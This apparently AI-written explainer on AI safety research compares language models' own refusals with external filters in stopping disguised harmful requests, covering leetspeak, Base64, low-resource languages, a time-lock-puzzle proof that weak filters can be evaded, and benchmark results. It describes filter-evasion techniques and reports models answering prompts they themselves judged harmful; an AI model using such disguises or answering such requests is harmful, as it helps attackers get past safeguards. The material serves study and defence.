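# Can a Language Model Recognize Disguised Harmful Requests Better Than Its External Filter?

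## The two places where a disguised request can be stopped

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give instructions for dangerous tasks, such as making a weapon or breaking into someone else's account. Developers put safeguards in two places to keep the model from helping with these tasks. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. An external filter is a separate system, usually smaller, that screens the user's prompt or the model's reply. The model that answers the user, with these safeguards around it, is called the protected model.

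People who want dangerous help can change how a request looks without changing what it means. They replace letters with digits, add accents, put a space after every letter, encode the whole text, or translate it into a low-resource language (one with little text in the training data, such as Yoruba or Khmer). Such a disguise, also called obfuscation, is useful only if the model can still recover the meaning, which capable models can often do and small filters often cannot. Researchers disagree about whether the model's ability to understand disguised requests makes its own refusal the stronger defense or lets the attack work.

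### The path of a request

Uber's customer-facing assistants use the usual arrangement. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how an input filter first blocks the user's message or lets it through. The protected model then works on the request and may look things up or call other software. An output filter checks the reply before the user gets it. The user has to wait for both checks, so Uber wanted verdicts in under 100 milliseconds.

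The input filter receives only the prompt. The protected model also receives its instructions and the earlier conversation, and it has to interpret the prompt to answer it. The output filter receives the reply, which can reveal a disguised request. If the model decodes an encoded prompt and answers in plain English, the filter doesn't need to decode anything.

That advantage disappears when the user also asks for a disguised reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses in both the input filter and the output filter that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had been using. Testers got past the input filter by scattering fragments of a request through harmless text. They got past the output filter by having the model use innocent names for sensitive things, which sometimes made the reply impossible to interpret without the prompt. Anthropic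 replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together while the model is still writing. It took about 50% more computation than the two filters had.

Ant Group's security team argues in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) against relying on the output check alone, because a model that can run code or operate other software may do irreversible damage before there is any reply to inspect. The team puts the input filter first and keeps the output filter as a backstop, partly for dangers that enter later through a document or a tool.

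A filter's block and a model's refusal look different to the user. In 2% of the cases in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a comparison of how models refuse, a safety filter blocked the request and the user got an error message. When the model itself refuses, it replies in its own words and usually gives a reason.

A refusal by the protected model adds little computation, since that model runs anyway, but a filter usually requires running a second model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives a time of 50 to 90 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card for a separate classifier with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and about 4 milliseconds for an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations instead of the text. Times in *REALGUARD* (2026) range from 29 milliseconds for Meta's filter Llama Guard 3-8B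 to 792 milliseconds for a filter that writes out its reasoning first.

Speed can matter more than cost when choosing a filter. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran the specialized filter Qwen3Guard one prompt at a time, which cost about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts and took 0.19 seconds per prompt. The much larger general model gpt-oss-120b cost about 6 cents per 1,000 prompts but took 0.72 seconds per prompt. The need for speed is a good reason to keep filters small, and their small size is probably one reason they struggle with disguised requests.

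### What a disguise does to the text

Here is a harmless instruction in four disguises. The leetspeak line replaces letters with similar-looking digits, following the letter table in *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025).

| Disguise | The sentence |
|---|---|
| None | Water the tomatoes tonight |
| Leetspeak | W473r 7h3 70m47035 70n16h7 |
| Diacritics | Wåtér thë tömåtöés tönîght |
| Spaced letters | W a t e r t h e t o m a t o e s t o n i g h t |
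| Base64 | V2F0ZXIgdGhlIHRvbWF0b2VzIHRvbmlnaHQ= |

A patient person can read everything here except the Base64, a standard encoding of data in 64 ordinary characters that anyone can reverse with free software. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 changes to the surface of a text, including invisible ones such as homoglyphs (a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a") and zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen. Waibl and colleagues also test simple ciphers, words drawn with keyboard symbols, and translation into low-resource languages.

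Whatever the disguise, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into units called tokens before the model receives it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that one common kind, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens, and rare strings are split into several. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the list of values that represents the token. A tokenizer built from web pages may have a token for "teh", because so many people mistype "the".

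This scheme splits leetspeak into unhelpful pieces. Some tokenizers, including GPT-4's, cut runs of digits into groups of three, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7". Similarly, "70m47035", leetspeak for "tomatoes", becomes "70", "m", "470" and "35", none of which relates to tomatoes. Ciphers also fragment text. When Zychlinski and Kainan moved every letter of a 613-character passage three places along the alphabet, the number of tokens GPT-4o's tokenizer produced rose from 128 to 294.

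A keyword list that contains "tomatoes" misses "70m47035" because the strings are different. Adding the new spelling helps very little. Seven of the eight letters in "tomatoes" can be swapped for digits in any combination, which gives 128 spellings, not counting those with accents or extra spaces. A small classifier is more flexible than a list, but if it was trained mostly on ordinary writing, it has had little chance to learn to connect such spellings with harm.

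Cleaning the text first can help. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a procedure called NFKC that turns many stylized characters back into plain ones. When Altıntaş and colleagues tested fourteen small models on harmless questions, Unicode styling reduced the models' accuracy by 53% on average, but by only 11% for the one whose tokenizer applies NFKC. NFKC doesn't decode leetspeak or Base64, and it removes formatting that a user may have wanted.

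The protected model starts from the same broken pieces, but it can often rejoin them, and researchers have some idea how. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models given text split into single characters rebuild the whole words internally, and that their later reasoning depends on the rebuilt words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) treats this rejoining as necessary on nearly every input, because tokenizers also split many words in ordinary text. Reading "t o m a t o e s" therefore extends a routine skill. Reading Base64 requires more, because the encoded text doesn't contain the original letters and the model must have learned the code.

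A larger model is not necessarily much better at understanding disguised text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters in the same way, and the models lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy, respectively, when the text was altered. Much larger commercial models did only modestly better. The gap in comprehension between a protected model and its filter therefore needs to be measured for each disguise, because comparing their parameter counts is a poor way to estimate it.

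### Reading, recognizing and refusing

To turn down a disguised request, a model has to work out what the user asked, recognize that it is harmful, and refuse. A model can do the first without doing the other two, though people who argue about disguises often assume otherwise.

A model can recognize a request as harmful and answer it anyway. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked models whether prompts were harmful and separately had them respond to the same prompts. The models often answered prompts they had classed as harmful, at rates of up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. Those models are old now and the rates may have changed, but the test shows that this recognition-refusal gap can exist. A filter also has to read and recognize a harmful request, but it doesn't have this gap because ordinary software blocks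 whatever it flags. The protected model has also learned to be helpful and to follow instructions, which can conflict with refusing.

What could be called the defense hypothesis is that a model can refuse harmful requests the filter misses because it understands them. A system cannot judge a request it cannot read, so the system that best understands disguised requests should also be the best at stopping them. A capable model may even treat the disguise as a sign of bad intent. Mariaccia and colleagues provide some support for this view, finding that general models simply asked whether a prompt was harmful did better overall than the specialized filters they tested.

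The exposure hypothesis starts from the premise that a disguised request is useful to an attacker only if the model can understand it. Zychlinski and Kainan describe encoded attacks as ones that the guardrail fails to interpret but the model understands. If refusal training used mostly plain language, it may not carry over to every code the model has learned elsewhere, and each new code the model learns gives attackers another way to disguise a request.

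Both hypotheses grant that the model reads more than the filter does. They part over what happens next, and a little arithmetic shows where. Let *m* be the share of disguised harmful requests that the input filter misses, *r* the share of those that the model reads, and *q* the share of the requests it reads that it goes on to refuse. Leaving the output filter aside, the share that gets an answer from a model that understood the question is

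*m* × *r* × (1 − *q*).

Better comprehension raises *r*, the share of disguised requests the model understands, which helps the attacker, but it may also raise *q*, the share of those requests it refuses. For example, if a weak model understands 20% of the disguised requests that reach it and refuses 20% of those, it answers 16% of the total. A stronger model that understands 95% would have to refuse about 83% of those to answer no more than 16%. The defense hypothesis predicts that *q* will rise at least that far, and the exposure hypothesis predicts that it won't.

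The formula leaves out the quality of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two attacks that fragment the prompt and disguise the output. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other, so an attacker who gets an answer may get a less accurate one.

### False alarms and misunderstandings

A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags. This figure means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags, because a filter that flags everything detects 100% of harmful prompts. Waibl and colleagues tested Lakera Guard, a classifier built to flag jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round safeguards) or injected instructions. It caught 95.3% of jailbreaks, the highest figure among the systems they tested, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in jailbreak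 form, so it barely separates harmful requests from harmless ones written that way. A company that chose to block anything in jailbreak form, whatever it asks for, would count fewer of these flags as mistakes.

Uber faced the same trade-off when choosing a filter. The smallest candidate, with 3 billion parameters, let through 11% of generic attacks, compared with 15% for the model Uber chose. But it approved only 49 to 67% of legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved 99 to 100%.

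When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. For example, if 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless prompts the tester picks. An early version of Anthropic's filters, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.5% of fairly easy chemistry questions and 26% of very hard ones, and larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. Disguise also causes false alarms, because people write harmless things oddly too. The compact filter in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean Russian requests (69 of 4,234) and 13.9% of harmless requests with altered text.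 The paper reports that lowering one error rate on disguised text, whether misses or false alarms, repeatedly raised the other. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), disguised Chinese characters made models miss more harmful text and raised false alarms on harmless text by 5.6 percentage points.

Detecting that a request is disguised is different from detecting that it is harmful. Zychlinski and Kainan can distinguish encoded text from plain English with over 99% accuracy by counting characters per token, but the count doesn't show what the text asks for. A filter that relied on it would also block harmless encoded requests, such as one about tomatoes.

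A test of the protected model that checks only for harmful help will count a confused reply as safe. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) therefore uses four labels: harmful compliance, where the model understands the request and gives usable help; safe response, where it understands and gives none; comprehension failure, where it doesn't understand; and a fourth label for replies too garbled to judge. One small model read "573p-by-573p", which is leetspeak for "step-by-step", as the dimensions of an image, 573 pixels by 573. That reply is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse if it understood the request. In Maddula's tests of five small models, most of the drop in harmful replies under leetspeak and Base64 came with comprehension failures.

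The same problem occurs in other languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audits 200 Chinese and Hindi replies labeled "non-harmful," all from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In just over half, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Among larger and closed models, genuine refusals made up 70 to 91% of such replies in every language tested. Two models can therefore have the same low harm score even if one mostly refuses harmful requests and the other often fails to handle the language.

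## What theory says about a filter weaker than the model it guards

Much of the theory behind the exposure hypothesis comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. They proposed two reasons why refusal training fails, designed attacks around each, and tried 30 methods on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The main test used 32 harmful prompts adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The researchers labeled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer, or unclear.

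### Two ways refusal training fails

Wei and colleagues call the first reason competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these aims conflict, for example by demanding a form of reply that a refusal wouldn't fit. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful prompts under one such demand, but only 6% when the researchers changed the demand so that a refusal would fit.

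The second reason, mismatched generalization, matters more for disguises. A model learns to read from a huge, varied collection of text, while refusal training uses a much smaller and narrower one. GPT-4 probably picked up Base64 from the web, and its refusal training probably included few or no requests in Base64. The model can therefore follow a harmful request in Base64 that it learned to refuse in plain text. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Wei and colleagues could confirm this only from how the models behaved.

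Their results differ a lot between disguises. In leetspeak, GPT-4 answered 3 of the 32 prompts and refused 27, and Claude refused all 32. When both the prompt and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 and refused 21. That pattern fits mismatched generalization, because leetspeak looks much more like ordinary writing than Base64 does. It also gives the defense hypothesis some support, since refusal training carried over to leetspeak quite well even in 2023.

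The strongest attacks combined several methods and got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the prompts and Claude to answer 84%. So when an attack that includes an encoding has a high success rate, the encoding may not be the only reason. Researchers still use the two categories. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, offers combined attacks as evidence for mismatched generalization.

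### How often a better reader has to refuse

The share of disguised requests that succeed is *m* × *r* × (1 − *q*), where *m* is the filter's miss rate, *r* is the model's reading rate and *q* is the model's refusal rate for the requests it reads. The following figures are invented and assume a filter that misses 70% of disguised requests.

| Model reads (*r*) | Model refuses what it reads (*q*) | Share of all disguised requests answered |
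|---|---|---|
| 35% | 60% | 9.8% |
| 95% | 60% | 26.6% |
| 95% | 85% | 10.0% |
| 95% | 95% | 3.3% |

If the model improves from reading 35% to reading 95% and refuses as often as before, the attacker's success nearly triples. To keep the risk where it was, the model has to refuse about 85% of what it reads. In general, the new refusal rate has to be at least

1 − (*r*₁ / *r*₂) × (1 − *q*₁),

where *r*₁ and *q*₁ are the old rates and *r*₂ is the new reading rate. The filter's miss rate cancels out, so the required refusal rate is the same for a good filter and a bad one, provided the filter stays the same. The developer could also leave refusal at 60% and improve the filter, but it would then have to miss only 26% of disguised requests instead of 70%.

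Wei and colleagues found something similar in their Base64 test, which involved no separate filter. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 29 of the 32 prompts, refused 2 and gave a harmful answer to 1. GPT-4 gave no unclear replies, refused 21 and gave harmful answers to 11. Each model refused about two-thirds of the prompts it seemed to understand, but GPT-4 would have had to refuse 31 of the 32 to give as few harmful answers as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three prompts are far too few to estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate reliably, but the results show that much of its apparent safety came from not understanding the prompts.

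The formula is exact if each rate is measured on the requests that reach that stage. In practice, researchers often measure the rates separately, perhaps testing comprehension on harmless sentences and refusal on undisguised requests. Multiplying those rates assumes that they are independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose half of the requests have a light disguise, and the filter misses 20% of them while the model can read them all. The other half have a heavy disguise, and the filter misses them all while the model can read only 10%. If the model refuses half of what it can read, multiplying the average rates gives 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.50, or 16.5%, as the share of requests that the filter misses and the model refuses. The true share is 7.5%, because the disguises that get past the filter also tend to be the ones the model can't read.

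The error can also make the system look safer than it is. A filter that catches the most blatant requests leaves the model with the borderline ones, which it is less likely to refuse, so a refusal rate measured on all requests would overstate how often the model refuses the requests that reach it.

### Does a safeguard have to match the model?

Wei and colleagues doubted that making models larger would fix either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do, whatever its size. Mismatched generalization may get worse with size, because refusal training has to cover every new skill. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, but the researchers suggested that GPT-5 might be able to.

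They concluded that developers may need "safety-capability parity," meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself. Their example is a filter that can't decode Base64 and so can't flag a request written in it. This is a good argument against relying on that filter, but matching the model's reading ability isn't enough. GPT-4's own refusal mechanism could use all of GPT-4's reading ability, and GPT-4 still answered a third of the Base64 prompts. Refusal training also has to be as broad as the model's skills, which is harder than choosing a bigger filter.

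Training a model against one kind of attack protects it only against that kind. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, refused every role-play attack in the test. But for each of the 32 prompts, at least one other attack got the model to answer.

Monitors can also fail for reasons other than a lack of capability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine language models whether an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group where a delivery address should be. A 20-line program got every case right. The models averaged 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%, and the more capable ones did no better, though the sample was small. Telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Spotting leaked data is a different task from judging harm,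 but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable monitor will notice more.

Xu also uses a classical bound that helps to separate two reasons why a filter might fail. If harmful and harmless cases are equally common, the accuracy of any monitor that reads a single text is at most

½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of text differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A reversible code such as Base64, applied to both kinds, leaves this distance unchanged, because it only gives each text a new spelling. The encoded prompt therefore contains everything a filter needs to judge it. What the filter may lack is the knowledge or the computing time to get at it.

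### Hiding a request behind a computation

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, examines input filters that use much less computing time than the model they guard. Its main theorem is that, under an assumption from cryptography, for some models no such filter can work.

The proof starts with an innocent prompt generator, a language model that writes harmless prompts like those of ordinary users. It must be able to produce a great many different prompts. The filter has to let nearly all of them through, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. Ball and colleagues then construct an adversarial generator, along with a protected model that gives harmful answers to its prompts. The filter can't tell these prompts from the innocent ones.

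The hiding place is a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can make one quickly, but solving it takes a set number of steps, *t*, that must be done one after another. The maker multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q* (unrelated to the refusal rate above), to get *n*, and picks a starting number *x*. The solution is the remainder after dividing *x* raised to the power 2^*t* by *n*. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square *x*, take the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeat this with each result, *t* times in all. The maker can take a shortcut by dividing 2^*t* by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and using the remainder as the exponent.

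With *n* = 33, *x* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11, so they can divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ gives the same answer, 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can recover them from their product. Extra processors don't help the solver, since each squaring needs the result of the one before.

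The construction then has four steps:

1. The adversarial generator makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request.
2. It converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random.
3. It uses this string to write a prompt. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number normally picks one. Here the string does the picking, so the result is an ordinary prompt, perhaps about tomatoes, whose exact choice of words carries the hidden bits.
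4. The protected model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If decryption gives nothing on its list of harmful requests, it answers the visible prompt as usual.

Recovering the random bits from the words takes some care, because different bits can produce the same token. If a token has a probability of three-quarters, for example, two random bits can decide whether to pick it, and three of the four combinations do. Nobody can tell from the token alone which of the three it was. Ball and colleagues solve this by using the leftover randomness to help choose later tokens, until the text determines all the bits.

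The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the string from truly random bits, which would have made the generator write its usual harmless prompts. Its detection rate can therefore barely exceed its false-positive rate. If it flags 1% of the innocent prompts, it will flag only about 1% of the adversarial ones, and the difference shrinks as the puzzles get larger.

All this assumes that the squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes. Nobody has proved that, though decades of cryptographic practice support it. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat slower and more powerful filters, but those require the model either to share a secret key with the attacker or to publish a key for attackers to use.

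### Filters that read the reply

An output filter has more information than an input filter, and Ball and colleagues let it run for longer than the model. They still prove that for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient output filter can tell harmful replies from harmless ones. Their proof locks the harmful content inside the reply, where someone with enough time can extract it later. The theorem matters only where harm is hard to judge from the text. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. If a model decodes a disguised request and replies with plain instructions, the theorem doesn't explain why an output filter would miss them.

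Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had reached a similar result without puzzles. Suppose a model can apply any reversible code the user asks for, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user can undo. Then "Water the tomatoes tonight" might stand for anything, and a filter that judges by meaning has to forbid every reply or none. With puzzles, the user and the model don't need to share a code, because anyone willing to do the computation can recover the message.

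### How far the proof reaches

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the model in the proof checks the word choices of every prompt for secret messages and answers any harmful request it finds there. Ball and colleagues concede that this model may be contrived, but they argue that an outside filter should work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. They add that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real losses before. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money) through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case.

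That is a fair reason to take the theorem seriously, but people have overstated what it proves. As Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, the theorem shows that filters fail for a specially built model. It doesn't show that anyone can get past the filter on a given model that a company has trained honestly. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went too far when it concluded that "there's always going to be a way to break through."

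The theorem also requires a large gap in speed. If the model can take *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about *t*^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one-half and the model could take a million steps, the filter would have to take fewer than a thousand, and the ratio between them would keep growing with *t*. A filter that is always a hundred times smaller than its model doesn't meet this condition, because that ratio is fixed. Only steps that can't run in parallel count, so a small filter that writes out long reasoning might take more of them than a large one that answers immediately.

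The version published a year later, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), compares Meta's filter Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, to much larger models such as GPT-5. It concludes that resources for safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability." This conclusion goes well beyond the theorem, which rules out much weaker filters in the worst case but doesn't establish how strong a filter has to be to catch ordinary disguises. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a filter as strong as the model would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that an attacker might fool such a filter with prompts designed for it, and that its developer would have to align it too.

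The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal state. An activation probe does have access, so it may avoid the problem. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticizes external guards mainly for lacking this access.

Unlike a time lock, leetspeak takes little computation to undo. Decoding "70m47035" takes eight table lookups, and a standard decoder reverses Base64 almost instantly. The lookup also changes real numbers, turning "7 tomatoes" into "t tomatoes," so a filter should check both the original and decoded text, which still means reading the prompt only twice. If a small filter would catch a request in plain English, decoding should let it catch the same request in leetspeak. The theorem therefore doesn't show that small filters must miss leetspeak, and when they do, their training or preprocessing is the more likely cause. In small experiments, Ball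 and colleagues found that most of the simple encodings they tried helped prompts get past two small filters, but those encodings take little computation to reverse, so the experiments don't test the time-lock argument.

Impossibility results of this kind don't give error rates either. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect output filter exists only when some algorithm can decide every case under the policy. If no algorithm can, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. Amer and colleagues stress that this puts no lower limit on the average error, so a filter could still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

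Simple disguises can still strain a small filter because there are so many of them. Tran's catalogue of 68 changes allows 4,556 ordered pairs, and a filter that tried to undo every pair would soon lose its speed advantage. A protected model may recognize many of the combinations without searching, because its training included so much odd text. Users can also explain a new code in the prompt, and the filter then has to apply the explanation to decode the request. Glukhov and colleagues argue that when a prompt's instructions amount to a program, running the model may be the only way to find out the result. A filter could block any prompt that defines its own code, but it would also block harmless word puzzles and many programming questions.

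## Benchmarks that ask filters and general models to judge the same prompts

Theory leaves open how often real filters miss disguised requests. BELLS, from July 2025, and BELLS-O, from June 2026 and since revised, are two benchmarks that help measure this. They come from CeSIA (the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety center) and its collaborators. In each, the researchers gave the same prompts to external filters and to generalist judges, which are ordinary language models, such as GPT-4, instructed only to say whether a prompt is harmful. Generalist judges can understand prompts about as well as the models that filters protect, so they should outperform the filters if the filters mainly lack understanding.

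### BELLS and the case for general models

Mariaccia and colleagues sorted the prompts in BELLS by how harmful they are and by whether they use a jailbreak. They collected 990 plain prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful prompts are spread evenly over 11 categories, such as fraud, hacking and privacy. They then turned plain prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreaks of three kinds. Syntactic jailbreaks change the characters, for example by encoding the text in Base64 or reversing it. Narrative jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or a role. Generative jailbreaks use a second language model that keeps rewriting the request to get it past the target.

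In January and February 2025 they tested six general models and five filters then on the market. They combined the results into a score:

¼ × *J* + ¼ × *P* + ½ × (1 − *F*)

Here *J* is the share of harmful jailbreaks that a system flags, *P* is the share of plain harmful requests it flags, and *F* is its false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts. All six general models scored higher than all five filters. Some of the results were:

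| System | Type | Harmful jailbreaks flagged | Plain harmful requests flagged | Plain harmless prompts flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | General model | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Filter | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Filter | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
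| LLM Guard | Filter | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The headings of the two detection columns appear to be swapped in the original table, and the table above corrects them. In the paper's breakdown of plain requests by category, Lakera Guard's detection rates average 66.5%, which matches the column headed "Adversarial Detection" in the original table. Most of the other systems fit the same pattern. The correction doesn't change the ranking, because the score weights both rates equally.

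With the headings corrected, the general models' lead on jailbreaks looks weaker. NeMo, Lakera Guard and LLM Guard all flagged more jailbreaks than Mistral Large did. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard lost most of their points on plain requests, which they almost never flagged. Both are designed to spot attacks, which partly explains this. But Mariaccia and colleagues argue that a filter in real use has to handle every kind of misuse.

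In the middle of the ranking, Mistral Large beat NeMo by only 0.005, and the margins of error are several times larger. NeMo is hardly a specialized classifier, since in this test it was the general model GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. GPT-4 helped label the prompts, which may have raised its own score a little, although people checked the borderline and harmful labels.

Syntactic jailbreaks, such as leetspeak or Base64, make up about 19% of *J*. Since *J* is a quarter of the score, they count for only roughly 5% of the total. The score also leaves out harmless prompts in jailbreak form, because Mariaccia and colleagues considered them ambiguous. A filter could therefore flag everything written in Base64 without losing points.

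LLM Guard and Prompt Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but failed on simple encodings such as Base64 and hexadecimal. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such filters learn the surface patterns of known attacks and don't really judge the content. This fits the results for LLM Guard, which flagged 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of request in plain English.

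### Judging a request harmful and answering it anyway

Mariaccia and colleagues' figures for the recognition-refusal gap, up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large, also come from BELLS and may overstate the gap. The paper's abstract describes them as cases where a model answered a prompt it had correctly identified as harmful. But according to the caption of the chart behind them, they also include the opposite case, where a model called a prompt harmless and then refused it. Some prompts were also borderline, such as a question about where to get a free copy of Adobe Photoshop. A model might class that as harmful and then reasonably suggest a free trial. The test records only whether the model answered, so it would count harmless answers like this one.

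Even a smaller gap would matter for disguised requests, because a judge's detection rate would overstate how often the same model refuses. Suppose a model, acting as a judge, flags 90 of 100 disguised harmful requests. If it would answer 27 of those 90 when a user sent them, it would refuse only the remaining 63, plus any of the other 10 that it refused without recognizing the harm. Mariaccia and colleagues suggest asking the model for a verdict first and acting on it. Researchers have also looked in models' internal activations for the reason a model would answer a request it can recognize as harmful.

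### Plain requests in BELLS-O

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers for BELLS-O, measuring detection rate, false-positive rate, speed and cost. The general models' advantage disappeared on plain requests. Qwen3Guard, a specialized filter with 8 billion parameters, flagged 94.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts and none of 300 harmless ones. The best generalist judge, gpt-oss-120b, flagged 93.5% of the harmful prompts and 0.3% of the harmless ones, and the difference in detection wasn't statistically significant. A version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters flagged 92.7% of the harmful prompts.

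Some of these differences reflect how a system separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial," which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmful. If they had counted it as harmless, the larger version would have flagged only 82.3% of the harmful prompts. Accuracy also depends on the instruction given to the judge. A longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. The researchers used the short instruction for every judge, so the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on plain requests understate its ability.

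They also found that a benchmark may favor a model related to the one that wrote its prompts. In an early run, the small general model Ministral 3B had a suspiciously high detection rate of about 97%. Another model from the same company, Mistral, had written some of the prompts, and Ministral may have picked up on that model's style. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, Ministral's detection rate fell to about 94%, while the other systems' rates barely changed.

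### Disguised requests in BELLS-O

For the disguised set, Waibl and colleagues started with 620 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They altered each one in nine ways, which together cover 13 jailbreak techniques, and ended up with 6,406 usable prompts. They gave these to 14 generalist judges and to five dedicated detectors, which are classifiers for spotting jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model). These are the median results for the four techniques that most resemble the disguises discussed so far:

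| Disguise | Judges: harmful flagged | Judges: harmless flagged | Detectors: harmful flagged | Detectors: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, including leetspeak | 91.4% | 2.1% | 54.7% | 43.0% |
| Low-resource language | 80.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Altered or split words | 91.0% | 0.5% | 38.4% | 51.0% |
| ASCII art | 10.1% | 0.5% | 43.1% | 44.0% |

The typical judge flagged most of the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones, except when the prompts used ASCII art (words drawn with keyboard symbols). The detectors did much worse. When the researchers altered or split words, two detectors flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. PIGuard flagged 39% of the harmful prompts and 51% of the harmless ones, and LLM Guard flagged 38% and 59%.

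Results varied widely around the medians. In low-resource languages, Lakera Guard flagged 83.2% of harmful prompts and 20.2% of harmless ones, while both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of either. The judges' detection rates ranged from 39.1% for Ministral 14B to 89.3% for GPT-5-nano, so a general model doesn't necessarily detect harmful prompts well in these languages.

No system handled ASCII art well. LLM Guard flagged every prompt in this form, harmful or harmless. Most of the judges flagged very little, probably because they couldn't read the words. If a protected model can't read them either, it can't give the attacker a useful answer, so missing such requests may do little harm. BELLS-O doesn't test this, because Waibl and colleagues never sent the prompts to a protected model.

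### Reading the request or reacting to the disguise

A system with a high detection rate on encoded prompts could be decoding them and recognizing the harm, or only treating any encoding as suspicious. BELLS-O helps distinguish these cases because its harmless prompts use the same encodings as its harmful ones.

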